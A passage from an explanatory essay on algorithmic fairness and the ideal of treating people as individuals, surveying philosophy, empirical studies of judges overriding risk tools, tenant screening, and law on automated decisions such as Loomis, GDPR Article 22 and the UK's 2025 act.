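One of his legal sources is also narrower than he suggests. He cites *Rice v. Cayetano*, an American case from 2000, for the view that judging someone by a generalisation about similar people fails to respect their unique personality. The relevant passage of the ruling, which the legal scholar Benjamin Eidelson quotes in *Respect, Individualism, and Colorblindness* (2020), is about ancestry. The Supreme Court struck down a rule that let only people of certain ancestry vote for the trustees of a trust for Native Hawaiians. Someone can agree with that ruling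 and still think it fair to judge a borrower by how other borrowers behaved.

### The smoker and the aptitude test

In Binns's example, an employer rejects a smoker because smokers work less hard on average. If the smoker complains, the employer could offer him an aptitude test instead. The employer would still be judging him by what other people did, though the test feels more individual because the score is his own. The employer can use the score to predict his work only because other people with high scores went on to do well. If he scores low, he can again complain that he is not those other people. A trial week would have the same problem, because the employer would have to assume that people who work well for a week usually keep it up.

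Schauer objects that assessments that look individual are generalisations too. Kasper Lippert-Rasmussen also accepts statistical evidence about people. Jorgensen reports that Lippert-Rasmussen also argues that more personalised treatment can leave a person worse off and can conflict with the principle that laws should be general and apply equally to everyone.

People often generalise about others without anyone minding. Beeghly (2018), in *Failing to Treat Persons as Individuals*, describes a five-year-old who loses her mother in a crowded grocery store. The child sees a stranger in an official-looking uniform, assumes the stranger is an employee and expects help. She judges the stranger by apparent group membership and has no interest in anything else about them, yet it is hard to believe that she has done anything wrong. Fairness sometimes even requires ignoring who someone is, as when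 Beeghly grades her students' work under labels such as "Student 61".

Schauer's objection defeats the literal form of individual justice, because an employer who could never generalise would learn nothing from experience. But the smoker still has a reason to prefer the aptitude test, which is closer to the work he would do and lets him show what he is capable of. If all judgement relies on generalisation, a critic of one generalisation has to explain what is wrong with it in particular.

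Beeghly's main example comes from Dewey's, a lunch counter in Philadelphia. In 1965, after managers told employees not to serve young troublemakers, the employees refused to serve anyone who looked queer. The Janus Society, a gay rights group, protested that people should be judged by their individual worth and conduct. Beeghly notes that this complaint would hold even if queer customers had been rowdier on average. Yet she argues that failing to treat people as individuals cannot be what makes stereotyping wrong in general. Depending on the interpretation, that theory either misidentifies which cases are wrong or does not adequately explain why they are wrong. She still gives the objection a more limited role.

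On Beeghly's view, using a credit model is not wrong merely because the model generalises. A critic would have to identify a further problem, such as prejudice, disrespect, harm or the entrenchment of oppression, none of which is present in the case of the lost child.

### Evidence, choices and agency

Lippert-Rasmussen himself interprets the right to be treated as an individual as a requirement about evidence. On his definition, which Munch and Knudsen quote in *Treating People as Individuals and as Members of Groups*, a decision-maker treats someone as an individual if and only if the treatment is informed by all relevant information reasonably available, whether statistical or not. They apply it to a head of admissions who throws away Muhammad's application because his name suggests he belongs to a racial group with a higher crime rate. The head of admissions failed to treat him as an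 individual because the application contained better evidence about him.

This account would forbid a lender to score people by postcode while ignoring the repayment records in its own files, but would allow a model that used everything relevant in those files. It even seems to require some uses of data that many people would find objectionable. If a father's convictions help to predict whether his son will reoffend, and the parole board has them on file, they are relevant and available, so the board would apparently have to consider them. Eidelson objects that the account treats a particular way of wronging someone as just a breach of a general duty to be careful with evidence.

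Eidelson distinguishes a thin and a thick sense of treating someone as an individual. In the thin sense, it means looking closely enough to avoid needless mistakes, which the owner of a gentle dog from a dangerous breed can also ask for. In the thick sense, it means respecting a person's individuality, which Eidelson thinks requires taking due account of what her "self-defining choices" reveal about her.

 

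The requirement does not rule out generalising, as Eidelson (2013) had already argued in *Treating People as Individuals*. In *Beyond "Fairness"* (2025), the philosopher Tashmia Sabera sums up his account as two conditions. The *character condition* is that we see a person's past decisions as their own. The *agency condition* is that we recognise that they can reflect on their inclinations and decide differently in future. Statistics are acceptable if they bear on the person's own choices and leave room for new ones. Nobody has to search for more individual evidence than is reasonable.

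On this account, a parole board may consider how prisoners with a similar history of choices behaved after release. It must not assume that a prisoner's childhood determines what he will do, or ignore the five years he has spent training for a trade. The evidential account would also include convictions of a prisoner's father, but the board can learn little from these about the son's choices.

Munch and Knudsen object that someone can fail to respect a person's autonomy while still respecting his individuality. A jailer who wrongfully locks someone up disregards his autonomy, but may know perfectly well who he is and what he has chosen. They propose that treating people as individuals means recognising their agency, their capacity to act on their own beliefs, desires and intentions. On this view, judging someone by race or sex without any evidence about these states fails to treat them as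 an individual. This improves the definition, but it would change few verdicts about predictive models, since scores that rest on a person's social category alone are objectionable on both accounts.

### Risk scores in criminal law

The question matters most where a prediction can deprive someone of their liberty. Jorgensen starts from the case of Charles Shonubi, whom an American court convicted of smuggling heroin on eight occasions. The trial court estimated the total as eight times the amount he was carrying when caught. After an appeal, prosecutors presented statistics on seizures from other smugglers at the same airport. The appeal court rejected these too, because they related to drug trafficking in general and not to Shonubi.

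Some philosophers explain such rulings by a right to the presumption that one obeys the law. But Shonubi's guilt was already settled, and Jorgensen thinks the right must cover sentencing as well. She interprets it as a claim to a fair share of the benefits and burdens of public law. Crimes by some people do not weaken other people's claim against extra scrutiny or punishment, even if they belong to the same demographic group. A feature may therefore count as a predictor in criminal law only if it meets three conditions:

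- *Control*: people can deliberately choose whether to have the feature.
- *Transparency*: the public knows that the feature counts, and roughly how, so that people can avoid it or contest its use.
- *Burdens*: any extra burden that people cannot avoid brings greater benefits to the same people who bear it.

These conditions rule out race, sex, age, neighbourhood, income, education, earlier contact with the police and friends with arrest records. Buying large quantities of ammonium nitrate, a fertiliser that can also serve as an explosive, could meet them. Many of the strongest predictors of street crime are ruled out, so Jorgensen doubts that a tool without them would be accurate enough to justify its use in bail decisions or street policing. She thinks prediction is most promising for financial fraud and other white-collar crime, where each offence has more victims and the suspects are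 usually well off, so extra scrutiny is little more than a nuisance to them.

Police might reply that criminals will exploit any public list of predictors. Jorgensen answers that this is a problem only if people can easily change the predictor without changing the conduct behind it. Practising for a law school admission test, for example, also improves the reasoning that law school requires. Similarly, someone who stops buying bomb ingredients because the police are watching becomes less dangerous.

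Her conditions leave some cases unclear. For example, people could have avoided the crimes that led to their earlier convictions, but they cannot now remove the convictions. She is also wary of using low scores only to release people, because the benefits would go to defendants without the markers of disadvantage, and the public might then lose interest in those still in jail. But it would be hard to justify to low-risk defendants that they must stay in jail to maintain that interest, and she admits that such a reform may still be an improvement.

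Sabera thinks Jorgensen concedes too much. She defends *negative retributivism*, the view that the state may punish only the guilty, and never more than they deserve. Since nobody deserves punishment for a crime they have not committed, she would forbid using predictions to justify punishment or policing, however fair and accurate they were. She would still allow the use of algorithms to look for the causes of crime, so that governments could design better policies on poverty or education. She would permit detention before a crime only in rare cases, based on what the person had already done.

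Sabera also argues that the control condition is less protective than it looks. Someone from a high-crime area with a badly funded school is more likely to have friends with arrest records, even though people appear to choose their friends. Jorgensen excludes friends' records, but the same problem could arise with features she allows. Sabera's other objection is that Jorgensen would treat white-collar offenders more harshly than violent ones, although violent crimes are more serious. This objection has force against longer sentences based on predictions, but much less against closer checks on company accounts, because those are not a punishment.

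Sabera would not let the state lock up a convicted person merely because a tool rated him likely to commit war crimes, and she accepts the risk that comes with this.

In *Beyond Algorithmic Equality*, Dancy (2026) argues for limits on the variables that can influence punishment. Risk tools may count financial stress, parental neglect, experiences of domestic violence or the criminality of relatives. Dancy argues that punishment should respond to how people behave when they have the knowledge and resources to choose between options. A woman whose risk score rises because her partner beat her did not choose the abuse. Her conduct on probation could count, if she had a real opportunity to comply. Sabera would not let a prediction lengthen her sentence even if it used only her conduct.

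### What is a person due?

The woman's complaint does not depend on how anyone else fares. She would have just as much reason to object if the court raised every victim's score by the same amount. Her complaint is one of non-comparative justice, like that of the good applicants to Fleisher's college that rejects everyone. The philosopher Joel Feinberg distinguished non-comparative from comparative justice in the 1970s. A non-comparative complaint appeals only to a person's own rights, needs or deserts, as when someone claims that an innocent person should go free. In *comparative justice*, what someone is due depends on how others fare, as in the claim that Black and white defendants should get equal sentences for the same crime.

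The sociologist Barbara Kiviat uses this distinction in *The Moral Affordances of Construing People as Cases* (*Sociological Theory*, 2023). A database stores each person as a *case*, a row of standard attributes such as age, income and number of missed payments. Rows are easy to compare, so an auditor can quickly check whether men and women receive loans at the same rate. But what someone deserves often depends on why things happened, what they intended and what else they could have done. A row of attributes usually leaves out these details, which a story conveys. Kiviat notes that judges who sent every jaywalker to prison for ten years would pass a test of equal treatment.

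Some of her evidence comes from American debates about credit scores. Critics of counting medical debt describe people who fall ill, have no choice about expensive treatment and then wait for an insurer to pay. Legislators describe pensioners whose scores are low because they prudently avoided borrowing for decades. Consumer advocates worry about poor families who put off paying a winter heating bill and intend to catch up in spring, but who look the same in the data as families who never meant to pay.

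Kiviat acknowledges that stories have drawbacks. They make it hard to see patterns across thousands of people, and they can bring back bias, for example when an employer explains away unequal hiring by insisting that he meant no harm. She also allows that some non-comparative claims need hardly any story, such as a claim to a right that depends only on where someone was born.

She goes too far in calling the fairness criteria in computer science entirely comparative. Strict calibration, for instance, rules out inflating everyone's score equally. But calibration is a standard of accuracy, so it cannot show whether a person deserves to lose a loan over a hospital bill.

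Non-comparative justice also differs from individual justice. A legislature that bans medical debt from credit scores responds to a non-comparative complaint with a general rule, so lenders don't have to consider each person's situation. Such rules work when many people share the same situation but do less for someone whose situation is unusual, and designers who write exceptions into software may think only of familiar types of people. According to a review in Jotwell, Kiviat and two co-authors found something like this in tenant screening, where discretion moved to an earlier stage and came to rely on cultural archetypes.

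### What people say about automated decisions

Some non-philosophers also object to generalisation. Binns, Van Kleek and colleagues (2018), in *'It's Reducing a Human Being to a Percentage'*, ran three studies in Britain on how people judge automated decisions. The fictional scenarios all ended badly for the person concerned, and involved a loan, a promotion, a car insurance premium, a frozen bank account and a passenger moved off an overbooked flight. Most scenarios came with one of four styles of explanation.

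| Style | What it tells the person | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Input influence | How much each input counted for or against them | Existing debts counted as minus 7 |
| Sensitivity | What change would have altered the result | With £2,000 more income, he would have got the loan |
| Case-based | What happened with the most similar past case | Claire, a driver with a similar record, had an accident the next year |
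| Demographic | How often people in the same categories get each result | The bank has frozen the accounts of 1.5% of women |

In the first study, 19 people each judged 15 cases in a laboratory while thinking aloud. Many objected strongly to statistical inference about people. One complained that the system was "reducing a human being to a percentage". Another thought it might be unfair to judge an applicant "by just comparing him to other people", because "he isn't the same person".

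Other participants accepted the statistics or asked only whether the sample was large enough. One found it reasonable to charge young men more for car insurance because they have more accidents. Some were more comfortable with predictions based on a person's own past than on other people's, and one approved of refusing a loan to a man with existing debts because he had "proven" that he could not repay. This view fits Eidelson's emphasis on choices better than individual justice, since a prediction from someone's own debts is still a generalisation.

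In the other two studies, both online, participants rated, among other things, whether the process was fair and the outcome deserved. In one, 325 people were split into five equal groups. Four groups saw a single style of explanation throughout, and the fifth saw none. The style had only a few significant effects, such as on the perceived fairness of the process in loan cases. The style mattered more in the other study, in which 65 people saw all four styles applied to the same person. Case-based explanations got the worst ratings, most consistently when compared with sensitivity explanations.

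All four styles of explanation described decisions by the same kind of statistical system, so the method of prediction cannot have caused the low ratings for the case-based style. Perhaps people dislike generalisation more when they can see the other person's name. They may have thought that one similar driver was poor evidence, or that advice about income was more useful. Binns and colleagues could not separate these reasons, and they note that the explanations also differed in length and format.

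The laboratory study is good evidence that people object to generalisation, but with only 19 participants it cannot show how common the objection is. The setting may also matter a great deal. In a 2025 survey by Johnson and a co-author, parents rated algorithms as fairer than traditional ways of allocating school resources, such as counsellors' judgement, parents' requests or a lottery. The survey did not repeat the 2018 experiments, in which every scenario ended in bad news. Parents were judging ways to share out something useful, and they compared the algorithm with alternatives.

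### Would more data catch the exceptions?

One participant in the laboratory suggested asking applicants more questions or making the algorithm more complicated. Developers often give the same reply to the demand for individual justice. If a reviewer would make an exception for someone who missed payments while in hospital, the lender can record hospital stays and let the model learn the exception, which would make its decisions both fairer and more accurate.

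Binns (2018), in *Imagining Data, Between Laplace's Demon and the Rule of Succession*, answers this reply by way of two ideas from the mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace. Laplace imagined an intellect, later known as his "demon", that knew the position of every object and every force in nature and could therefore predict the future with certainty. He also gave a rule for people who know only what has happened before. If an event has occurred s times in n trials, the *rule of succession* puts the probability that it will occur next time at

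(s + 1)/(n + 2)

Laplace applied his rule of succession to the sunrise. After about 1.8 million recorded mornings without an exception, the rule puts the chance that the sun will not rise tomorrow at about one in 1.8 million, without using any astronomy. Likewise, if 60 of 100 similar borrowers defaulted, the rule gives the next one a 60% chance of default (61/102) without explaining why borrowers default. Laplace's demon would know whether each borrower will default, so it would not give any of them a 60% chance. Binns objects that people treat models that work like the rule as if they were close to the demon.

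He gives two reasons why more data will not close the gap. The first is that the necessary data may never exist. If a bank refuses everyone with a low credit score, it never finds out which of them would have repaid, and a court that detains everyone with a high risk score has the same problem. This difficulty is serious, but more so for courts than for banks. A bank could lend small sums to a random sample of the people it would normally refuse, and accept some losses to learn who repays. A court would find it much harder to justify releasing prisoners at random.

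Binns's second reason is that justice also involves comparing the world with what it could have been. A woman's qualifications may understate her ability because the college that awarded them was biased against women. If her future managers are biased too, their reviews will understate her performance, and a model trained on such reviews will predict low ratings for her. Correcting this means asking what she would have achieved if her college and workplace had been fair. Answering that requires a theory of how discrimination works and a view of what a just society would look like, which Binns regards as partly a political question.

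This second argument concerns injustice rather than exceptions. The model is wrong about the borrower who was in hospital, and better data could help him. The woman's predicted ratings, however, may be perfectly accurate. Even an employer who could predict her ratings perfectly would still turn her down, because the reviews she was going to receive would be unfair.

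## Can a human reviewer give each case individual judgement?

Agencies and companies often respond to complaints about automated decisions by leaving the final step to a person. Binns (2022), in *Human Judgment in algorithmic loops*, observes that arguments for this practice often appeal implicitly to individual justice, the ideal of judging each case on its own merits. He argues that only human judgement can meaningfully serve this ideal. On this view, individual justice requires a human, but not every reviewer will necessarily achieve it, and it need not outweigh all other aims.

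### Individual justice alongside consistency and non-discrimination

This is because a reviewer can consider information and mitigating circumstances that the algorithm cannot, as Binns explained in his earlier paper on individual and group fairness. For instance, a reviewer could phone the two benefit claimants who reported late and drop the penalty for the one who was caring for a dying parent, even though the form had no box for his reason.

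But justice has other dimensions, and Binns names consistency and non-discrimination. If a colleague fines another carer in the same position, that carer has a legitimate complaint, even if both reviewers thought hard about their cases. The agency could restore consistency by instructing all staff to waive penalties for carers, but that would be a general rule, and a carer who had also hidden a job would benefit from it unless someone looked at his case separately.

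Discrimination is harder to detect when every decision has its own reasons. A reviewer may find the stories of people like herself more convincing, but an auditor could not see this in any single file and would have to compare her decisions about many men and women. She could reply that no two cases were alike, which would be true if she had judged each on its merits.

### Who gets a human's attention?

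The other difficulty Binns raises is that an agency may apply human judgement unevenly. Because staff time is scarce, it may let software decide the clear cases and send only the rest to a person.

Two hypothetical towns have 1,000 benefit claimants each. Software alone decides cases with a risk score below 0.3 or above 0.7, and caseworkers decide the rest, which number 300 in the first town and 100 in the second. At every score level, 5% of claimants have a good excuse that the records omit, and caseworkers recognise every such excuse they see. They therefore excuse 15 of the 50 people with a good excuse in the first town and 5 of 50 in the second. Someone with a good excuse is three times as likely to benefit from it in the first town, although the software and the caseworkers apply the same standards in both.

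Sending the middle scores to a person also selects the wrong cases for review. A score of 0.5 means that the recorded facts are mixed, not that an important fact is missing. The carer might score 0.9 because of his late reports and never reach a caseworker. Reviewing a random 20% of claimants would take the same amount of work and find about 10 of the 50 excuses in each town. Letting claimants ask for a review would be better targeted, but would favour people who know that they can ask.

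Some courts also hold hearings for only some defendants. Manchanda, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Do Judges Behave Like Algorithms?*, studied bail decisions in Harris County, Texas. Defendants there go home without a bail hearing if pretrial staff find them eligible for a personal bond, which requires no payment before release, and the magistrate agrees. Otherwise, the magistrate hears from the prosecutor and the public defender before deciding. Few people will complain about missing a hearing if they are released anyway. But an agency that used software to refuse high-risk claims without a hearing would deny hearings to the people who most needed them.

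### What happens in a full hearing

Manchanda and colleagues also tested how far magistrates decide cases individually in the hearings themselves. Their data cover 22,361 cases heard by 21 magistrates between 2020 and 2025. For each magistrate, they generated small decision trees, which are short sequences of yes-or-no questions about recorded facts such as age or earlier warrants. They kept every tree that matched the magistrate's decisions about as well as the best one.

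About 18% of the decisions did not fit any tree in the magistrate's set. The researchers read the paperwork for 100 of these cases and traced all of them to mistakes on forms, criminal records from outside the county, or details that the magistrate knew and the data lacked. One defendant had missed an earlier court date because he was in custody elsewhere, and the magistrate released him. In two family assault cases with the same class of charge, the magistrate granted a personal bond to a man who had slammed a car door on a woman's ankle, but not to one who had repeatedly punched his wife and hit their baby.

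Manchanda and colleagues treated such cases as noise and removed them. For 17 of the 21 magistrates, a decision tree with at most five levels of questions then reproduced at least 85% of the remaining decisions. Counting the removed cases as failures lowers 85% to about 70% for a magistrate with an average share of such cases. The removed cases are also the ones in which individual judgement is most likely to have played a part. Even so, a few recorded facts are enough to reproduce most of what these magistrates decided after hearing both sides.

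The magistrates were much less consistent with each other than with themselves. In matched cases with similar records, the same magistrate reached the same result 76% of the time, but two different magistrates agreed only about 55% of the time. Unrecorded differences between the cases would lower both figures, so they are unlikely to explain the gap. The trees for one pair of magistrates disagreed about 94% of defendants aged 24 or under. A 22-year-old who came before one of these two instead of the other got a different rule about young people rather than a more individual decision.

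Race was among the 15 most important variables for 12 of the 21 magistrates. This is a reason to look more closely at those magistrates' decisions, but it does not establish discrimination, because race may correlate with facts missing from the data.

### When people override the tool

A reviewer who follows every recommendation adds nothing to it, so the value of human review depends largely on the cases where reviewers disagree with the software. In *Man and Machine*, a review of research on judges and risk tools, Dyevre and Shahvaroughi (2026) distinguish three influences on a judge's prediction: recorded facts, which the tool also uses; relevant facts that nobody recorded; and noise, such as a defendant's manner or the judge's tiredness. An override improves a prediction only if the judge gains more from the unrecorded facts than she loses to noise.

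Dyevre and Shahvaroughi conclude that risk tools have so far had at most modest effects on pretrial and sentencing decisions. In the first randomised field trial, which covered 1,891 cases, judges followed the tool's recommendations 70% of the time. The rates of false positives and false negatives did not differ significantly from those in cases without the tool, and this held across gender and race. Solove and Matsumi (2024) warn that people often perform badly when they review algorithmic output. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi found many overrides and little sign that judges simply defer to the software, as is commonly feared.

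Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2023) examined bail decisions in a large city in the eastern United States in *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, the most detailed study of such overrides. Some judges override a tool only because they want to release more people, which does not make them worse at predicting. The researchers therefore compared each judge with the tool at the same release rate. Nobody knows how detained defendants would have behaved if released, so the researchers estimated this from the nearly random assignment of cases to stricter and more lenient judges.

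Judges' overrides of the tool raised misconduct before trial, such as missing court or a new arrest, by an average of 2.4 percentage points, or 15%. Ninety per cent of the judges did worse than the tool, and nearly 70% made overrides that were no better than random. The other 10% beat the tool on both accuracy and fairness.

The more skilled and less skilled judges used the recorded facts in much the same way but differed in how they used other information. In a survey, the more skilled judges gave more weight to mental health, substance abuse and financial resources, while the less skilled gave more weight to demographic factors such as race. The less skilled judges also became more likely to detain low-risk defendants after hearing a case in which someone else had been arrested for a serious violent offence while on release. This is the opposite of individual justice, because a defendant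 is detained over what someone else did.

Accuracy is a reasonable test here because the law allows bail judges in that city to consider only the risk of misconduct. It would be a poor test at sentencing, where a judge may have good reasons to be merciful to someone who is likely to reoffend.

Results differ elsewhere. The review cites a study in which a widely used bail tool's recommendations produced more false positives than judges' own decisions, so a reviewer can also correct a tool that is too harsh. *Striking a Balance* (Assamidanov and Powell, 2023) examined 8,352 parole cases in Georgia with risk scores close to a cut-off between supervision levels.

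| Officer's choice | Cases | New arrest within three years | White parolees |
|---|---|---|---|
| Followed the tool | 6,157 | 62% | 43% |
| Chose stricter supervision | 1,254 | 55% | 35% |
| Chose lighter supervision | 941 | 63% | 42% |

Assamidanov and Powell used the random assignment of officers to parolees and found that stricter overrides reduced new arrests, while lighter ones had no significant effect. A stricter override means more supervision, which could reduce new arrests even if officers chose people at random, so the reduction doesn't show that the officers saw something the tool missed. The lighter overrides are better evidence of good judgement, since these parolees did about as well with less supervision.

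Non-white parolees made up a larger share of the stricter overrides than of the cases in which officers followed the tool. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi also report that in Virginia, judges' departures from a sentencing tool tended to mean longer sentences for Black defendants. In *Who decides?*, McKay (2025) reports that recommendations in Kentucky changed bail decisions even when the underlying risk predictions stayed the same. An early draft of Albright (2023) found that recommending leniency widened the gap between Black and white defendants with identical risk scores, because decision-makers differed in how closely they followed the recommendations. An audit of only the Kentucky tool would have missed this gap.

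### Exceptions for tenants

*Exceptions in the Algorithmic Age*, by Barbara Kiviat, Sara Sternberg Greene and Hesu Yoon (*American Journal of Sociology*, January 2026), examines how landlords treat rental applicants with bad records. According to Stanford Social Innovation Review, the researchers interviewed 88 people involved in leasing decisions in Durham, North Carolina, and San Jose, California. They chose many interviewees at random from rental websites and separately recruited people who were harder to find, such as small owners and senior executives. Some landlords judged applicants case by case, while others, mostly larger ones, used screening software with rules set in advance.

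Both kinds of landlord were more willing to overlook a bad record if they thought the applicant was not at fault, had reformed, or had done something irrelevant to being a tenant. A small landlord could ring an applicant and ask why she had missed a payment. Jotwell reports that landlords who worked this way would sometimes forgive even serious criminal histories if the explanation was persuasive. A company that used software had to choose a category and forgive everyone in it or no one. Such companies would not forgive past evictions, because an exception for blameless tenants would also have let in the worst ones.

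The software therefore favoured people whose troubles were familiar and easy to identify in a credit report. According to an abstract of an earlier version in NYU Furman Center's *Furman Center Spring Speaker Series* (2024), only applicants with the most "culturally salient and institutionally legible" circumstances benefit. Medical debt is the clearest example. Screening companies told some large landlords that it helped to predict unpaid rent, but the landlords chose to ignore it, as Greene recalls in Duke Law's *Professor Sara Sternberg Greene discusses the impact of negative records* (2025). The landlords were much harder on credit card debt, although people who fall ill often pay their bills by credit card. An employee of a large landlord described turning away a mother of two who had fallen into debt after escaping an abusive partner. The employee sympathised but believed that fair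 housing law required the same screening for everyone.

Case-by-case judgement could have helped this woman if she had found a small landlord willing to listen. But small landlords were most flexible when an applicant told a sympathetic story and made a personal connection, and people are not equally good at this or equally likely to get a fair hearing. The interviews show how landlords reason, but not how many applicants each method let in or whether the landlords' decisions matched their accounts.

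### What the law guarantees

The Wisconsin Supreme Court considered this question in *State v. Loomis* (2016). Eric Loomis had pleaded guilty to fleeing a traffic officer and driving a vehicle without its owner's consent, and the report prepared for his sentencing included COMPAS scores. He argued that relying on data about groups violated his right to an individualised sentence. The court disagreed, because the judge had other information and was free to reject the score. It ruled that judges may consider such scores but may not use them to decide whether to imprison someone or for how long. It also required any report that includes the scores to carry written warnings, including one that the scores identify groups of high-risk offenders, not particular individuals.

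Daly, in *Artificial Administration in Action*, reads the ruling as an attempt to fit the tool into the moral judgement that sentencing requires. Geddes (2022), however, argues in *The Death of the Legal Subject* that courts' growing use of predictive algorithms is incompatible with the law's commitment to individualised justice. The ruling leaves the decision to a judge, but a judge who has read that a defendant is high-risk may not know whether that rating affected the sentence, and the defendant has no way of finding out.

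In the European Union, Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people a right not to be subject to decisions that are based solely on automated processing and have legal or similarly serious effects. The exceptions are decisions that are necessary for a contract, authorised by law, or made with the person's explicit consent. Under the contract and consent exceptions, the person can still demand human intervention, express a view and contest the decision.

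Two rulings of the EU's Court of Justice extend this protection. In *SCHUFA* (2023), a German credit agency calculated the probability that a loan applicant would repay, and a bank refused her the loan. The court held that calculating the score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. A company therefore cannot always avoid Article 22 by having an employee sign the refusal. In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), a mobile phone company refused a customer a contract worth €10 a month after an automated credit check. The court held that she was entitled to an intelligible explanation of how the system had used her data, and that handing over a formula would not be enough. It suggested that a company could explain how different data would have changed the result, much like the sensitivity explanations in Binns's experiments.

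The European Commission proposed in November 2025 to reword Article 22 so that an automated decision could count as necessary for a contract even if a human could have made it. The law firm Legance (2026) described the GDPR reform as deadlocked in May 2026, and delegations received a further compromise text later that month (Council of the EU, *Digital Omnibus*, 2026). A parallel reform of the EU's AI Act, which includes a new timetable for the rules on high-risk systems, moved faster, and the Council adopted it on 29 June (Digital Policy Alert, 2026). Those rules require that someone be able to oversee and override such a system, but they do not guarantee that a person will read each applicant's file.

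Britain went further with the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025, which replaced its version of Article 22 with provisions that took effect on 5 February 2026. The new provisions turn a general ban with narrow exceptions into a more permissive system with safeguards, as Erskine-Fox explains in *Automated decision-making in a post-DUAA world*. A decision counts as solely automated only if it lacks "meaningful human involvement".

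| | A human | An explanation | A hearing |
|---|---|---|---|
| *State v. Loomis* | A judge decides, and the score may not be decisive | Warnings about the score, but not its formula | The ordinary sentencing hearing |
| EU law | Intervention on request, where contract or consent allows automation | How the system used the person's data | A right to express a view and contest the decision |
| UK law | Intervention on request | Information about the decision | A right to make representations and contest the decision |

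None of these laws requires the human to set aside what happened in other cases. A reviewer who reads the file, listens to the applicant and then refuses the loan because similar borrowers defaulted could satisfy all of them. Huq (2020) observed in *A Right to a Human Decision* that no jurisdiction had precisely defined the right to a human decision. The British data protection regulator, the ICO (2026), finds evidence that organisations apply meaningful human involvement inconsistently.

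### Could a language model read the whole file?

The tools in these studies take a fixed list of facts, but a large language model can read police reports, clinical notes and a letter from the person concerned. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi mention that such models could predict behaviour from unstructured records, but caution that this would raise new questions about whether the predictions are valid and how courts should use them.

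A model of this kind would avoid much of what critics dislike about risk scores. In Harris County, the magistrate's notes recorded that a defendant had missed court because he was in custody elsewhere. The data set had no column for this, but a language model could have read the notes and taken it into account. The mother who left an abusive partner could have explained her debts in a letter, and the model could have considered it even if nobody at the screening company had foreseen her situation. *The Right to be an Exception to a Data-Driven Rule* (Cen and Raghavan, 2022) points out that every data-driven rule has exceptions. A language model could recognise some that nobody had thought to write into the rule.

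Yet the model would still judge her by patterns in what other people wrote and did. It learned from an enormous amount of text what a letter like hers usually means and how people tend to respond to it. If two applicants sent in identical files, it would give them the same chances, even if one of the letters was a lie. Her full story may be unique, but a reference class containing only her has no track record to learn from, so the model can assess her only by her resemblance to others. On the literal definition of individual justice, it generalises just as a risk score does, though from far more detail.

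But human reviewers generalise too, as Schauer pointed out, so generalising alone cannot disqualify the model. If individual justice only requires considering facts and reasons that nobody listed in advance, a language model may be able to do that. Binns's claim that only humans can serve individual justice must therefore rest on some other difference between humans and models.

Solove and Matsumi argue that decisions about people involve emotional and moral considerations that algorithms are not yet ready to handle and perhaps never will be. This is partly a claim about what the technology can do, so better models could weaken it. Responsibility is a more durable difference between a human reviewer and a model. A magistrate who makes an exception can answer for it to the defendant and to a higher court, and nothing comparable happens to a model that gets a case wrong. This is a reason to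 want a person to be accountable for the decision, but it does not show that she will assess the case better than the model did.

A language model could also read every file in full, which would ease the shortage of human attention that concerns Binns. With one model in place of 21 magistrates, a defendant's outcome would depend less on who was on duty, but any bias in the model would affect every case. The model might also favour well-told or familiar stories, as the landlords did. An agency could check for this by giving the model the same facts in fluent and in clumsy prose and seeing whether its decision changes.

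## What does a criterion miss when it ignores how a model is used?

A language model that read every file and gave fluent and clumsy letters the same weight would still be only one part of a court or a bank. Critics who say that fairness criteria ignore context often mean that they ignore this larger system. Binns's idea that different spheres of life call for different criteria covers only part of that context. "Context" can also mean the organisation that uses the model, the injustice that shaped its data, or the decision it serves. General-purpose language models add a difficulty, because nobody knows in advance what that decision will be.

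### The organisation around the model

Computer science students learn early to describe a system by its inputs and outputs and to ignore the rest, a habit called *abstraction*. Selbst, boyd and colleagues (2019), in *Fairness and Abstraction in Sociotechnical Systems*, argue that this habit misleads researchers who treat fairness as a property of a model. In their view, fairness and justice are properties of social and legal systems, such as criminal justice or employment, not of the tools used within them. They describe five "traps" that people who overlook this can fall into.

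The *framing trap* is to leave out part of the system that produces the outcome. A bail tool produces a score, but the judge decides whether the defendant is released. Suppose a tool flags 30% of the defendants who would not reoffend in each of two groups. If judges detain 90% of those flagged in one group and 60% in the other, and release everyone else, they detain 27% of the non-reoffenders in the first group and 18% in the second. The court's false positive rates then differ even though the tool's are equal. In *What If Algorithmic Fairness Is a Category Error?* (2025), the computer scientist Arvind Narayanan cites Megan Stevenson's study of bail in Kentucky, which found that judges in mostly white rural counties had relaxed their decisions more than judges in mixed urban areas. White defendants therefore gained more from risk scores overall, although both groups gained about equally within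 any one county.

The *portability trap* is moving a tool into a setting it does not suit. Programmers value code they can reuse, and the same code can predict loan defaults, rearrests or poor performance at work. One research team designed a "fair wrapper" that could go around any classifier. But every fairness method makes assumptions, such as Friedler and colleagues' "we're all equal". An assumption that is reasonable in one court may be wrong in another.

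The *formalism trap* is the mistake of treating a formula as the whole meaning of fairness. A formula cannot determine which errors matter most. Wrongly rejecting a good candidate's résumé ends her application, while wrongly accepting a weak one leads to an unnecessary interview. In criminal justice, the more serious error may be keeping a harmless person locked up. Formulas also leave out reasons and procedures, which matter in law. The four-fifths rule, for example, is only the first step in an American discrimination case. The employer can reply that its hiring test is job-related and necessary for the business, and the applicant can then try to show that the employer refused an equally effective test that discriminates less.

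The *ripple effect trap* is to forget that a new tool changes the system around it. Ferrara's example is a route planner that improves traffic flow but takes passing trade away from local shops. The *solutionism trap* is to assume that the best remedy must be technical. If defendants miss hearings because they lack transport, a free bus to court may do more good than a risk score.

A defender of the criteria can reply that fairness in this wider sense is much harder to measure and enforce. An auditor can calculate error rates from a table but cannot judge from one whether a court as a whole is fair, and a regulator cannot easily punish a breach that nobody can define. Narayanan's own experience supports this reply. He reports that campaigners have found it much harder to win procedural protections, such as appeals, than to get organisations to fix statistical disparities. One reason is that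 appeals need staff, and organisations often automate to save on staff.

The reply is stronger against some traps than others. An auditor can largely avoid the framing trap by checking whether judges detain Black and white defendants with the same score equally often, which applies the same kind of statistics to the judge's decision instead of the tool's output. No such adjustment avoids the solutionism trap, because data about a risk tool do not show whether a bus would have worked better.

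### The injustice behind the data

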